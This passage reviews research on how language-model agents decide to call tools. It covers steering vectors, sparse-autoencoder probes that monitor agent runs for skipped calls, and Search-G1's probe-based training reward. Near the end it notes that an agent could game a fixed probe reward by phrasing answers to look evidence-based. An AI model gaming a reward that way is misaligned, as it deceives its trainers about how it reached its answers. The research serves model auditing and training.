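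They wrote pairs of coding prompts that differ in one verb. The model calls the tool when asked to "write" a function and replies in text when asked to "discuss" it. They then removed parts of the surrounding prompt, which describes the model's role and the tools and includes a template for formatting calls. The table gives the average probability of a call for a neutral request and for one asking for analysis.

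| Parts of the prompt present | Neutral request | Analysis request |
|---|---|---|
| Role, tool descriptions and format template | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| Role and tool descriptions | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| Role and format template | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Format template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |

The format template creates a strong tendency to call tools, and the tool descriptions make that tendency depend on the request. Empty turns and unrelated questions led to no calls, so the tendency also depends on having a task. This tendency may be why the models in When2Tool used tools so freely, although Gong's team didn't test that benchmark.

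The same team took the average hidden state for "write" prompts, at the last token and layer 24 of 36, and subtracted the average for "discuss" prompts. Adding this vector to new analysis prompts made the model call the tool every time, and subtracting it from new "write" prompts stopped every call. After the team adjusted its length, the vector also worked in both directions on 100 pairs of web search prompts. In long customer-service conversations with many tools, adding it produced a call at 70.0% of the points where the model would have replied in text, and subtracting it prevented 36.7% of calls. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect in these conversations.

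Gong and colleagues found that the features activated by analysis requests push against the call direction more strongly than the features activated by "write" push toward it. The team labels some of the opposing features as signalling that a tool is unnecessary. When they switched off the five strongest opposing features, the model called the tool for 25.5% of analysis requests, up from none. The same imbalance appeared in all seven models they tested, though the vector carried over poorly to other domains and to differently worded requests in one of them, Granite 3.3 8B.

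The arrangement resembles the default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the model suppresses when it recognises a name. In Gong's experiments, however, the suppressing signal comes from the type of request. Both prompts in a pair contain the same coding task, so the pairs can't show whether a gap in the model's knowledge affects the vector. The team also selected pairs in which the verb changed the decision, and didn't assess whether the tool calls were appropriate. Discussing a function may require no tool. A similar effect in search would be a problem, because a user who asks an agent to "discuss" an obscure politician needs accurate facts as much as one who asks it to "find" them.

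### Monitoring an agent step by step

Both of these studies mainly concern the start of a reply, but an agent may have to decide again whether to call a tool after every result. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, train probes for these repeated decisions on recorded agent runs from Nvidia's Nemotron dataset. They average the hidden states of the last 32 tokens before each action, convert them into sparse autoencoder features and train a linear probe on selected features. Their label is the next action in the dataset, so "tool needed" means that the recorded run called a tool at that point, not that either probed model (GPT-OSS-20B or Gemma 3 27B) would have failed without one.

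| Actual label | GPT-OSS: predicted no tool | GPT-OSS: predicted tool | Gemma: predicted no tool | Gemma: predicted tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 741 | 225 | 610 | 284 |
| Tool | 267 | 760 | 236 | 691 |

The GPT-OSS probe was right on 1,501 of 1,993 steps, or 75.3%, and the Gemma probe on 1,301 of 1,821, or 71.4%. Probes on the unconverted hidden states did better, at 81.8% and 81.0%. Tatsat and Shater accept this lower accuracy because features with readable labels let an auditor see what triggered a warning. The labels are not very informative so far. The leading GPT-OSS features include numerical data, legal language and measurements, which suggests that the probe relies heavily on the kind of request. Removing the ten leading features changed four of ten predictions, but this tests only the probe, because the team did not change the model's own processing.

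When GPT-OSS replayed held-out runs, it skipped 34.2% of the calls in the reference runs. The probe flagged about 258 of the 343 omissions. At the false-alarm rate in the table, it would also have flagged roughly 200 steps where the model was right not to make a call. A little over half of its omission warnings would then be correct, which could be acceptable for a second check but not for blocking the agent.

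On another benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a monitor that always predicted "tool" would have done as well as the GPT-OSS probe and better than the Gemma probe. Without retraining, the GPT-OSS probe agreed with the reference on 87.7% of steps and the Gemma probe on 77.7%. About 88% of the steps must have required a tool, because Gemma itself called one on nearly every step, whether or not the reference did, and matched the reference 87.6% of the time.

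### Hidden states as a training reward

The methods above all correct a model that has already been trained. *Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, August 2026) instead uses probes to train a better searcher. It starts from a weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning for search agents. During training, the model attempts each question several times, and an update makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, correct attempts all earn the same reward, whether the model answered from memory, found the answer in a document or searched four times for something it already knew.

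Search-G1 distinguishes them with two probes, which the paper calls readouts:

- One reads the end of the prompt and estimates b, the probability that the model would answer correctly closed-book. Its labels come from running the model without search.
- The other reads the hidden state at the final answer and estimates d, the probability that the answer depends on the retrieved text. To get its labels, the team deletes the retrieved passages from a finished attempt, lets the model answer again and checks whether the answer changes.

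A correct answer then earns

1 + α·b, if the model didn't search

1 + λ·d·(1 − b) − η·c, if it did

where c is 1 if the model searched more than once and 0 otherwise, and α, λ and η are constants. Every correct answer earns more than any wrong one, so the agent can't gain by giving up accuracy for better search habits.

Suppose α and λ are both 0.5 and η is 0.1. For a question the model almost certainly knows (b = 0.9), a correct direct answer earns 1.45, while a correct answer after a search that made little difference (d = 0.2) earns 1.01. For a question it probably doesn't know (b = 0.1), a correct answer after one useful search (d = 0.9) earns about 1.41, while a lucky direct answer earns 1.05. A second search would lower the 1.41 to about 1.31.

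The factor 1 − b matters because a reward based only on the use of evidence would encourage needless searches. The measure of dependence has a weakness, because the team deletes the passages but keeps the model's reasoning. If the model has already copied "born in Edmonton" from a page into its reasoning, it can give the same answer after the deletion, and the label will wrongly indicate that the evidence didn't matter.

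Training the model makes such probes out of date. The model may learn to answer questions it used to fail, or lose the ability to answer others. It also searches and reasons differently, producing kinds of attempts that were absent from the probes' training data. Its hidden states change too, so the probes' old weights may no longer fit them. Between refits, Search-G1 avoids this last problem by running each attempt through the same frozen copy of the model on which it trained the probes. But that copy still reflects an earlier version's knowledge, so Search-G1 periodically copies the latest model, repeats the closed-book and deletion tests on a fixed set of questions, and refits both probes.

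Any fixed reward gives the agent an incentive to find behaviour that scores well for the wrong reasons, such as phrasing an answer in a way the probe associates with evidence. Refitting on new labels from actual deletions would probably also expose some of this behaviour.

Cheng, Ma and colleagues trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat models and tested them on Natural Questions, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. The smaller model could initially answer only 14% of Natural Questions without searching, so it could safely skip few searches. They report accuracy competitive with other search agents, answers that depend more on the retrieved evidence, and fewer searches in their main comparisons. Those comparisons test the whole method, including the new reward, so they don't show how much refitting helped.

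### The gap that commercial models leave

Some commercial models already search selectively without an external probe. An October 2026 audit of five commercial models found that some searched on over 90% of questions about events after their training cutoff but on only 1% of familiar questions. A probe adds little in these cases because a recent date or a famous subject usually makes it obvious whether to search.

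A probe has more room to help with facts that are old enough to have been in the training data but that the model may not have learned, such as Michael J. Fox's birthplace. On such questions, it would have to beat the model's own decisions about when to search, using the same number of searches. Only the companies that develop the models could run that test.
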